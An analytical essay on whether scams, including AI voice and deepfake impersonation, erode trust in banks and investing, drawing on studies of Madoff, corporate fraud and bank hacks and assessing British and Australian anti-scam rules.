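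The model treats p as the chance of fraud in a single year, which suits an adviser who could run off with the money at any time. It fits impersonation less well, because an impersonator's offer is fake from the start, so an investor whose first payment is safe can go on earning for years. Over ten years at 7%, the honest gain is about 97%, and the limit on p rises from 6.5% to 49%. Few people would accept a 49% chance of losing their savings, since most dislike a large loss more than they like an equal gain. Even so, fear of impersonators should deter long-term savers less than the 6.5% figure suggests.

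Guiso and colleagues argued that it isn't necessarily irrational to believe that 6% of investments are fraudulent. Investors can learn little from a century of share prices about whether a particular broker is honest. The researchers cited an estimate that more than half of corporate fraud goes undetected, and pointed out that official figures won't reassure people who distrust them.

They also tested the idea on a survey of 1,943 Dutch households. About 38% of respondents said that most people can be trusted. This group was more likely to own shares, by half the average ownership rate, and the difference held after the researchers allowed for attitudes to risk and general optimism. Trust rose very little with wealth, so a lack of trust could explain why many rich people own no shares, since the cost of opening an account is unlikely to stop them. But trusting people may differ from others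 in ways the survey didn't measure. Better evidence comes from events that suddenly reduced trust in some places and not in others.

### When caution only works by refusing

The trust condition treats p as fixed, but customers can lower the risk they actually take by spotting fakes. Suppose a customer receives 10,000 offers over a lifetime and 1 in 100 is fake. If she rejects 80% of the fakes and 5% of the honest offers, about 0.2% of the offers she accepts are fake. If she can't tell them apart, the share stays at 1% however many she refuses:

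| Customer | Fakes accepted | Honest offers accepted | Fakes among accepted offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 9,900 | 1.0% |
| Rejects 80% of fakes, 5% of honest offers | 20 | 9,405 | 0.2% |
| Can't tell, refuses half | 50 | 4,950 | 1.0% |
| Can't tell, refuses 90% | 10 | 990 | 1.0% |

The customer who can't tell fakes from honest offers can accept fewer fakes only by accepting fewer offers of both kinds. To get down to 20 fakes, she would have to refuse 7,920 honest offers, 16 times as many as the customer who is good at spotting fakes.

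At 1 in 100, though, the risk is well below the 6.5% limit, so the average offer is still worth taking and neither customer has good reason to give up. But if 1 offer in 10 is fake, about 2.3% of the offers the first customer accepts will be fake, and she should carry on investing. The second customer faces a 10% risk on any offer she accepts, so she should stop. Someone with the detection rates measured for cloned voices would face a risk of about 6%, just below the limit.

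AI could therefore cause a chilling effect without increasing the number of scams, by turning the first customer into the second. But this would happen only where fakes are already fairly common, or where people believe they are. The share of fakes could easily be above 6.5% among share-trading advertisements on social media, and refusing all such advertisements would be sensible. It is probably much lower among calls claiming to be from a customer's own bank, and refusing those would do more harm.

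### Communities with Madoff's victims

In December 2008 Bernard Madoff's investment firm turned out to be a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones. Madoff had chaired the NASDAQ stock exchange, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission regulated his firm. Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018), in *Trust Busting*, used a court list of his clients to find where the victims lived. They then compared 3,951 other investment advisers before and after the collapse, according to how many victims lived in the states where each adviser had clients. They left out any adviser alleged to have invested with Madoff, so clients who withdrew were reacting to someone else's fraud.

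Clients withdrew more money from advisers with more exposure. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation, a measure of how much exposure varied among advisers, reduced the assets they managed by 4.9%. Across the industry, Gurun and colleagues estimated withdrawals of US$363 billion. The court ordered US$17 billion in restitution, so the victims' losses could explain less than 5% of the withdrawals, and most of the money must have belonged to people Madoff had never cheated.

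The industry total is less reliable than the comparison behind it because the researchers applied the average effect to every adviser's assets. A few huge firms manage much of the money, and their clients may have reacted differently. Even half that total would be about ten times the restitution.

Some of the money went into banks. Deposits grew by about 4% more in postcodes with at least one victim than in similar places without one, an estimated increase of US$97 billion, or 27% of what people had withdrawn from advisers. Where the rest went is unclear. The study left out advisers to mutual funds, which pool many people's investments, so some clients may have moved to those funds and stayed in the share market.

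The extra deposits were over 5% in a victim's own postcode and almost 3% within ten miles, but the researchers could detect none further away. Withdrawals from advisers were concentrated in states with both many victims and large Jewish populations, because Madoff had found many clients through Jewish social circles and charities. Gurun and colleagues concluded that people lost trust mainly through those they knew, and less through the news. They found no sign that the money came back, even after four years.

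Advisers who also did financial planning, which usually means getting to know a client's affairs, lost almost nothing. Others went out of business, and a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised an adviser's chance of closing in 2009 or 2010 by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.7%. These firms had no known part in the fraud, and their closures are the kind of loss Akerlof described.

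The main reason for doubt is that Madoff was exposed in the middle of the financial crisis. His victims tended to be older and wealthier, and people like them might have moved their money to banks anyway. To check, the researchers compared areas matched on age, income and wealth, and got similar results. They also found no such pattern in other years, including those after the 2000 technology crash. It is hard to see what else would have moved money out of honest advisers in these places at that time.

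### Corporate scandals and share ownership

Frauds less exceptional than Madoff's seem to have a similar effect. In *Corporate Scandals and Household Stock Market Participation*, Giannetti and Wang (2015) collected 704 cases from 1980 to 2009 in which American companies had misreported their finances. They matched these to a long-running household survey, assuming that people hear most about companies based in their own state.

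After more frauds came to light in a state, fewer households there owned shares. An increase of one standard deviation in revealed fraud lowered the share of households that owned them by about 1.2 percentage points from an average of 31%, a relative fall of about 4%. Shareholders became more likely to sell all their shares, and they moved money into bonds, insurance and similar products. Other households became slightly less likely to buy any shares, though that result was weaker.

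Using a stockbroker's records of more than 30,000 households, Giannetti and Wang found that even people who had never held shares in the fraudulent companies sold, so losses on those shares don't explain the selling. They sold shares in companies from other states and in unrelated industries, which looks more like losing faith in the market than working out which company might be the next fraud.

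A weak local economy could expose frauds and also force people to sell their shares, so the researchers looked for frauds that came to light for another reason. The auditing firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the scandal at the energy company Enron, and all its clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had a strong incentive to report old problems, so more frauds emerged in states where Andersen had had more clients. An increase of one standard deviation in fraud revealed this way raised a shareholder's chance of leaving the market from 28% to 35%.

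That figure is probably too high for an ordinary scandal, because newspapers were covering corporate fraud heavily at the time. The average case got about 160 articles in 2003, compared with fewer than 20 in the 1990s. The test also found no clear effect on people entering the market. It suggests that publicity matters, whereas the Madoff study found that personal contact accounted for most of the effect. Both could be true, since a national story may matter more to people who also know a victim. AI scams get plenty of publicity, but their victims are scattered and many tell nobody, so fear may spread less from person to person than it did after Madoff.

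Fraud can affect how people invest for a long time. Among households in the same state in the same year, those that had lived through more local frauds owned fewer shares. An increase of one standard deviation in lifetime experience of local fraud lowered the chance of owning any shares by 4% and the proportion of wealth held in shares by almost 10%.

The growth of investing in Australia rules out a collapse of confidence, but it could easily hide an effect as large as the one Giannetti and Wang measured.

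### Bank customers who leave

People can do without shares more easily than without a bank account, so after a fraud, a bank's customers may be more likely to change banks than to stop using banks.

Vamsi Kanuri, Sriram Somanchi and Rahul Telang examined five years of records on 422,953 customers of a large American bank. Kanuri writes in *Customers can become more loyal if their banks solve fraud cases* that 22,953 of them had suffered one fraud. The bank refunded every victim but identified the culprit only about 13% of the time. Victims who never learned who did it were 40% more likely to leave than customers who had not been defrauded. Roddel (2025) reported in *Banks that identify fraudsters increase loyalty, retain more defrauded customers* that 62% fewer left when the bank found the culprit.

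If 50 in every 1,000 customers would normally leave, this means 70 in 1,000 leave after an unsolved fraud and 19 after a solved one. The refund alone was not enough to keep people. A follow-up experiment suggested that their decision depended on whether they believed the bank could protect their accounts. New customers and those who rarely dealt with the bank were the most likely to leave. The benefit of a solved case lasted longer than the damage from an unsolved one, which faded over time. Solved cases may have been simpler or less upsetting from the start, so finding more culprits might not keep as many customers as the comparison implies.

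Scam victims are often worse off than these customers were. WTOP's *Should Banks Hunt Down Fraudsters?* (2025) explained that American banks must refund transfers customers didn't authorise, but not payments they were tricked into making. Someone who has sent their savings to a fake trading platform may get no refund, and the bank is unlikely to identify an overseas gang. That victim might be even more likely to leave, or might blame themselves and stay.

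Attacks on banks by outsiders resemble AI fraud more closely than Madoff's fraud does, because the bank isn't the criminal. In *Cyberattacks on Small Banks and the Impact on Local Banking Markets*, Gogolin, Lim and Vallascas studied 16 hacks of small American banks between 2005 and 2017. Over the following three years, deposits at the hacked banks' branches grew about 20 percentage points less than at similar-sized banks in the same counties. The hacked banks had to offer savers higher interest. Customers who probably knew less about cyber risk reacted most. With only 16 attacks in the sample, the 20-point estimate could easily be too high or too low.

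Much of the money seems to have stayed in banking. Nearby branches of large banks gained deposits, while other small banks didn't. Gogolin and colleagues call this a "flight to reputation". It is much less harmful than people keeping cash at home, but it may make credit harder for local businesses to get, because small banks are often better at lending to them.

Customers who lose trust in a bank don't always choose a large bank instead. Yang (2025), in *Trust as an entry barrier*, studied the scandal at Wells Fargo, a large American bank whose staff had opened accounts without customers' permission. Borrowers more exposed to the scandal became more likely to get their mortgages from fintech lenders, newer firms that operate mainly online. Where customers go seems to depend on who let them down, since large banks look safer after a small bank is hacked, while newcomers look more attractive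 after a large bank cheats.

In India, depositors who withdrew money after regulators punished their banks apparently took the vast majority of it out of the banking system, according to research described in Chicago Booth's *Are Big Bank Penalties Good or Bad for the Financial System?* During the study period, 2000 to 2014, Indian deposit insurance covered only 100,000 rupees (about US$1,210) and was slow to pay. American insurance covers US$250,000. The trust condition predicts that Indian savers would be more likely than American savers to leave banking, because they had more to lose if their fears were right.

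But insurance doesn't remove the fear completely. Elon University's *Elon research examines the financial fallout of bank data breaches* described a study of American banks by Isarin Durongkadej and Emily Wang, in which insured deposits often dipped in the quarter when a bank disclosed a breach. Those customers would have been repaid if the bank had failed, so they may have been more worried about their personal details, or just annoyed.

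### From crooked insiders to impersonators

Unlike AI scammers, most of these fraudsters were who they claimed to be. Madoff was a regulated adviser, and the managers who misreported company accounts ran those companies, so their crimes gave people a reason to doubt genuine firms. When a scammer imitates a bank, the real bank has done nothing wrong, and its customers learn only that some callers are not who they claim to be. That gives them no obvious reason to take money away from an adviser they have met and dealt with for years.

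Impersonation should do more damage at first contact, when a customer has no history with the firm and has to decide whether the approach is real. Firms would then gain fewer new customers but keep most of their existing ones. The financial planners who kept their clients after Madoff's collapse fit that prediction, as do the longer-standing bank customers who were less likely to leave. But Giannetti and Wang found clearer effects on people leaving the share market than on people joining it, so their results may be a poor guide to the size of an effect that mainly deters new customers.

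Fraud could also keep customers where they are. Someone who ignores every unfamiliar offer will stay with their current bank and fund, even if a smaller rival is cheaper. Investment and saving might then hold up while competition suffers. That would be harmful, but it would not be the withdrawal from finance that Court's phrase suggests.

No field study seems to have measured yet how deepfake scams change where people put their money. The closest recent work is an interview study, *A Cross-Country Evaluation of Sentiment Toward Digital Payment Systems in Africa* (2026), in which people in three African countries described fears of scams that came from the news and other people's stories as well as from experience. These fears extended to every kind of digital payment the researchers asked about. Some people also distrusted the agents and bank clerks they dealt with face to face, who could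 cheat them while pretending to help. This is some evidence that suspicion can spread well beyond the service a scammer used, but interviews can't show how many payments people gave up because of it.

Even a measured withdrawal isn't always a loss, because some people are right to pull out. Anyone who left Madoff's firm in time and kept what they took out did very well. But leaving an honest adviser could be expensive. American shares returned 28% in 2009, so someone who moved US$100,000 from shares to a bank at the start of that year missed a gain of about US$28,000. They could not have known the market would recover, but the fraud that frightened them had no bearing on whether it would.

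Public warnings can lead people to refuse more honest offers or fewer. Advice to hang up and ring the bank on a known number can reduce these refusals by helping people tell real callers from fake ones. Telling people that fakes are now almost impossible to spot raises p and gives them no way to lower it except by refusing more offers.

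## Countermeasures and the evidence that they work

Measures against scams can also delay honest people. If a bank stops one fraudulent transfer but delays a hundred genuine ones, its customers may trust it less even though they have lost less money. Researchers need to count false alarms and abandoned payments as well as losses to judge whether a measure protects confidence.

### Removing scams before people see them

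Takedowns cause honest customers the least trouble, but their benefit is hard to judge. Removing a scam site prevents a loss only if someone would otherwise have paid and the scammer doesn't replace the site.

The National Anti-Scam Centre has also run "fusion cells", temporary teams of officials and companies that each work on one kind of scam. Mallesons' *Countdown to the SPF* (2026), a law firm's update on scam regulation, lists their results. The investment scam team had more than 1,000 scam advertisements and 220 websites removed. The job scam team referred 836 cryptocurrency wallets to exchanges, and its intelligence led Meta, the owner of Facebook, to remove about 29,000 accounts. That team published its final report in May 2025, yet job scam losses reported to Scamwatch rose by about 80% that year. Losses might have risen further without the team's work, but we can't tell from the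 number of accounts removed.

Singapore has better evidence because it measures outcomes for the public. It introduced anti-scam measures for large online platforms in 2024, and reported scam cases on the covered services fell by about 37% between 2024 and 2025, according to IANS's *Singapore tightens online scam safeguards for major platforms*. Scammers may have moved to other services, though, and the figure has no comparison group. New codes published in August 2026 require social media companies to verify advertisers' identities and allow only licensed providers to target financial advertisements at Singapore users. These rules will mostly inconvenience honest advertisers. Companies have until 31 January 2027 to comply.

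### Helping people recognise the real firm

ASIC introduced a tool in 2026 for checking a licensed firm's website. Such a tool can make people more willing to deal with honest firms, because they can check a firm instead of refusing everyone. But people have to be suspicious enough to use it, and the scripts ASIC published in April were written to calm that suspicion.

Since 1 July 2026, organisations that send texts under a brand name have had to register the name. Phones label texts from unregistered names "Unverified", so people see the warning without having to look anything up. Phones also group these texts in a single thread, so a fake bank text should no longer appear among the bank's real ones. A small business that forgot to register will look suspicious too. Some people may also trust a text more because it has no label, even if it came from an ordinary mobile number.

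Under Confirmation of Payee, when a customer makes a payment, the bank compares the name they enter with the name on the receiving account. If a scammer has changed the account number on a builder's invoice, the names probably won't match, and the customer can ring the builder to check. This suits payment redirection scams but is less useful against investment scams, whose victims may intend to pay the scammer's company or accept an excuse for the mismatch. Legitimate payments will also set off warnings when a business's trading name differs from the name on its account.

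A complaint from April 2026 involved customers of Bendigo and Adelaide Bank who forwarded a payment instruction to the bank and then went to a branch to make the payment. The instruction carried a second bank's logo, but the account belonged to a scammer at a third bank. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), a free service that settles disputes between customers and financial firms, ordered Bendigo to refund $475,000. Mallesons explain that staff would have found the mismatch if they had checked the number identifying the receiving bank. Confirmation of Payee would have caught the fraud only if the name on the scammer's account differed from the payee name entered for the payment.

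### Warnings and holds

Banks can warn a customer about a payment or hold it for a day or two. A warning may not persuade a customer whom the scammer has already coached. In CommBank's survey, 30% of scam victims had suspected a scam and gone ahead, so a message that the payment might be a scam would have told them little. A hold gives the victim time to talk to someone else and the bank time to look into the receiving account.

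Warnings may work better when the bank has a specific reason to worry. Singapore's police and banks sent more than 3,300 text alerts to over 2,700 customers they had identified as potential victims. CNA's *Over S$46 million in potential scam losses averted in joint operation* (2026) gives the official estimate of the losses averted, which comes to about S$17,000 per customer. That estimate depends on how much those customers would have lost without the alerts, which is hard to know without a similar group who received none.

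Sarah Court discussed the inconvenience of such checks at ASIC's November forum. She said the financial industry had spent a lot of time designing a system "to remove all friction", but that customers were now coming to accept some. Her own bank asks whether she is sure about a new payment and tells her it will hold the money for a couple of days. She thought the system might have to go "full circle". According to ASIC's transcript, Michele Bullock disagreed a little and called for "a risk-based approach", because instant payments may be a bad idea in some circumstances and "absolutely fine" in others.

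An invented example shows why Bullock's point matters. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 payments are scams, and a bank's check holds 80% of the scams and 1% of the genuine payments. Suppose too that the riskiest 5% of payments include 70 of the scams:

| | Payments checked | Scams held | Genuine payments held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every payment | 100,000 | 80 | 999 |
| Check the riskiest 5% | 5,000 | 56 | 49 |

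Checking only the risky payments misses 24 more scams but avoids 950 false alarms. The better choice depends on how much harm each mistake does. Losing a retirement fund is far worse than waiting two days, but delaying a house deposit can also be expensive.

Real banks may produce many false alarms. CBA blocks 52,000 payments a day for suspected fraud, or about 19 million a year, while there were only 274,577 reports of scam losses in all of Australia in 2025. Card fraud must explain part of the gap, since a thief may try the same stolen card many times, but some of the blocked payments, perhaps a large share, were probably genuine.

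### Checks on borrowers and account holders

Two banking associations want lenders to be able to check borrowers' incomes against tax office data. The burden would fall mainly on honest borrowers whose tax records don't match their current income, such as someone who has just started a business, because the lender would need to ask them for more evidence of income.

Criminals can also open bank accounts in other people's names. Since March 2026, people whose identities scammers have used this way have been able to complain to AFCA about the bank, even if they were never its customers. This gives banks another reason to check applicants' identities.

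Banks also need to apply their checks consistently, because a criminal with a cloned voice will look for the least protected channel. In June 2026 the Federal Court ordered HSBC to pay a $35 million penalty. ASIC had alleged that the bank applied biometric and device checks inconsistently across the different ways customers could give instructions, and that it failed to tell customers promptly how to regain full use of their accounts after they reported an unauthorised transaction.

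### Britain's refund rule

Since October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to refund most people whom scammers trick into sending money, a crime known there as authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The victim's bank usually has to pay within five business days and then recovers half from the firm that received the money. Before the rule, receiving firms generally paid nothing, so they had less reason to find and close the accounts scammers used.

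The bank must refund up to £85,000 per claim, but can deduct up to £100. It can refuse a customer who wasn't careful enough, unless a vulnerability made the scam harder for them to resist. The rule excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts.

The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate it. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) compared the rule's first year with 2023, using data from 23 firms that handle 95% of payments on Faster Payments, Britain's main instant transfer system. The value of scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Scam payments fell from around 40,000 a month to 35,000, and the share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%.

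Showing that the rule caused the fall is harder, because the rule applied to every firm at once and left no unaffected group for comparison. Frontier's main evidence is that scams fell most at the firms that previously had the highest fraud rates, and so the most room for improvement. But firms often improve after an unusually bad year anyway. Firms also told Frontier that the rule was an important reason they strengthened their controls, which makes a real effect more likely.

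Some scammers seem to have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses from international APP scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they had been growing before the rule began. Frontier's estimate of the rule's net benefit depends heavily on how much of this shift the rule caused:

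| Effect of the rule | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Measured fall in scams | 73 |
| Extra costs to payment firms | 44 to 56 |
| Net benefit | 17 to 29 |
| Possible further fall in scams not yet reported | 18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused it all | 39 |
| Net benefit after both adjustments | −4 to 8 |

The rule roughly breaks even on the last line, which excludes any scams the rule pushed towards cryptocurrency. Frontier thinks the true benefit is higher, because AI and the growth of online payments would probably have increased scams without the rule. That is reasonable, but it assumes part of what Court's first claim is meant to establish.

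Newer figures are less encouraging. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reported that APP losses rose by 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million. The figures come from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, which counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier counts it when the scam happened. Frontier used this difference to explain why UK Finance's figures had also risen in 2025, since many victims of investment scams take a long time to notice. That explanation is weaker for 2026, because fewer of the claims closed that year should date from before the rule. UK Finance also includes scams the rule doesn't cover, so the rise could be further evidence that scammers have moved to those.

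The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* says there is no evidence for some critics' prediction that refunds would make customers reckless. But in a January 2025 survey that Frontier cites, only 24% of consumers knew the policy existed, so it could not yet have made most of them careless. Their behaviour could still change if more of them learn about it.

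Low awareness also limits how much refunds can raise confidence. In the simplified model of trust, with a 7% return, a 65% refund raises the perceived chance of fraud above which people should stop investing from 6.5% to about 17%. But it can only reassure people who expect to be paid. Frontier didn't measure confidence directly and thought any effect so far was likely to be limited.

Customers can't be sure of a refund even if they know the rule. The share of losses refunded ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, partly because firms recorded cases differently. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because the customer had not been careful enough, while others rejected none for that reason. The regulator planned to consult on changes in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

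Frontier also looked for harm to honest customers. Firms had added checks, mostly on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, international payments and customers who seemed vulnerable or suspicious. Use of Faster Payments kept growing. One provider of open banking, which lets people pay from their bank account through another company's app, said extra approval screens might make some customers abandon a payment. Its completion rate stayed broadly stable, though this is one provider over one year. The evidence rules out a large retreat from instant payments, but it could easily miss harm to a smaller group, such as people who now find it harder to send money to family overseas.

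### The Scams Prevention Framework

Australia has chosen to give companies duties and make them compensate victims when they fail to meet them. The Scams Prevention Framework covers banks, telecommunications companies and three kinds of digital platform: social media, internet search and instant messaging. It imposes six duties. HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out what they would require of a bank under the government's draft code:

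| Duty | What a bank would have to do |
|---|---|
| Govern | Adopt anti-scam policies and train staff |
| Prevent | Check payee names, give targeted warnings and limit high-risk payments |
| Detect | Monitor accounts and identify customers a scam has affected |
| Report | Share intelligence about scams, under rules still to come |
| Disrupt | Block scammers' accounts, try to recall payments and undo mistaken blocks |
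| Respond | Take reports, handle complaints and work with other companies involved |

ASIC will supervise the banks, the communications regulator will supervise telecommunications companies, and the competition regulator will supervise platforms and the framework as a whole. Penalties can reach $50 million, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, and victims will be able to sue. The code sets a minimum, so a large bank that faces greater risks may need to do more.

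Most of this was not yet in force in December 2026:

| Part of the framework | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Act | In force since February 2025 |
| Designation of the three sectors | In force since May 2026 |
| Companies' membership of AFCA | Compulsory since 1 September 2026 |
| Most duties on companies | Start on 31 March 2027 |
| Detailed codes for each sector | Cannot start before 31 March 2027 |
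| Sharing of scam intelligence | Due by the end of 2027 |
| Automatic refunds and rules for dividing liability | Proposed |

The Act bound no company until the government designated the sectors. The codes will start on 31 March 2027 or the day after they are registered, whichever is later (Australian Treasury, 2026). The government made the *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework) Rules 2026* (2026) on 31 August, but they mostly define terms and exempt some companies.

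Mallesons' *AFCA consults on proposed Scam Rules ahead of SPF launch* (2026) explains that AFCA's draft rules cover only events on or after 31 March 2027, so someone who loses money to a scam in December 2026 will have no claim under the framework, even if they complain after March. Until then, victims can rely on AFCA's existing powers. Since March 2026, AFCA has been able to examine the bank that received the money as well as the victim's own. It can award up to $631,500 for direct losses. The draft rules would double that to $1,263,000 per scam and allow up to $12,600 from each company for distress and other non-financial harm.

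### Who should pay

The government has proposed that companies automatically refund verified losses under $3,000. Since the median loss on Scamwatch is $400, most people who report a loss there would fall below the limit. But people with small losses need the money least, and someone who loses $200,000 of superannuation would still have to show that a bank, platform or phone company had breached its duties. The consumer group CHOICE is cautious about their chances, writing that AFCA will "theoretically" be able to order banks to compensate victims.

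The strongest reason to prefer Britain's approach is that victims don't have to prove what went wrong inside a company. Australia's draft rules would help a little by requiring banks to give customers who complain a statement about whether the bank complied. AFCA can also demand documents from companies and name them in its decisions, which are binding on the company if the customer accepts them. Even so, a victim who needs a finding of fault is less certain of compensation than one with a right to a refund, and uncertain compensation is less likely to reassure other customers.

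Banks object to paying for frauds that begin elsewhere. International Banker's *Digital Fraud* (2026) argues that they are often expected to compensate victims of scams that start outside their control. Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026) reported UK Finance's figure that two-thirds of APP scams begin on technology platforms, and its complaint that technology firms profit from fraud. A platform that sells a scammer an advertisement is paid whether or not anyone loses money, so without some liability it has little financial reason to turn the scammer away. A platform could reply that it sees only the advertisement, while the bank sees a customer sending their savings to a new account. Each sees a different part of the scam, which is a good reason to give both of them duties.

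Under the Australian proposal, companies that had broken their duties would usually share a loss equally. Suppose a platform, a phone company and two banks all fail to stop a $100,000 scam. Each would pay $25,000, so if refunds were the only concern, none of them would spend $40,000 to prevent the scam, even though that is less than the total loss. Penalties are meant to provide the missing incentive. If only one company broke its duties, it would pay the full $100,000, so each company has a stronger reason to act when the others are meeting their duties.

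Companies outside the three sectors would not share the cost. Cryptocurrency exchanges are the most obvious omission, given Britain's experience, but the superannuation funds that hold many people's largest savings are also left out. Australian banks would still have to limit high-risk payments, which could include transfers to exchanges. DECA (2026), the industry association for digital asset businesses, supports the framework but fears that the codes could affect those businesses disproportionately. If banks become wary of every transfer to an exchange, honest exchanges will lose customers because of scams they had no part in.

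Court told the forum that existing laws were largely sufficient and that "the toolkit is okay", but that the international discussion about new AI laws wasn't finished. For banks, the HSBC penalty supports her view, because ASIC won it under a general duty to provide services efficiently, honestly and fairly. The argument is weaker for platforms, which don't hold the financial services licence that carries this duty. The framework will fill much of that gap once its duties begin. Danielle Wood, of the Productivity Commission, told the same panel that any new regulation should be weighed against its costs. Court agreed, but said the public increasingly expected that "nothing should ever go wrong".

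That expectation could push banks to hold too many payments, because a missed scam leads to an angry victim and perhaps a penalty, while most people whose payments are delayed just wait. To limit this, the draft code would require banks to assess the risks of a block and reverse mistaken ones as soon as practicable, with penalties if they don't. Regulators could check whether banks are striking the right balance by asking them how many held payments were genuine, and how many of those customers gave up on the payment.
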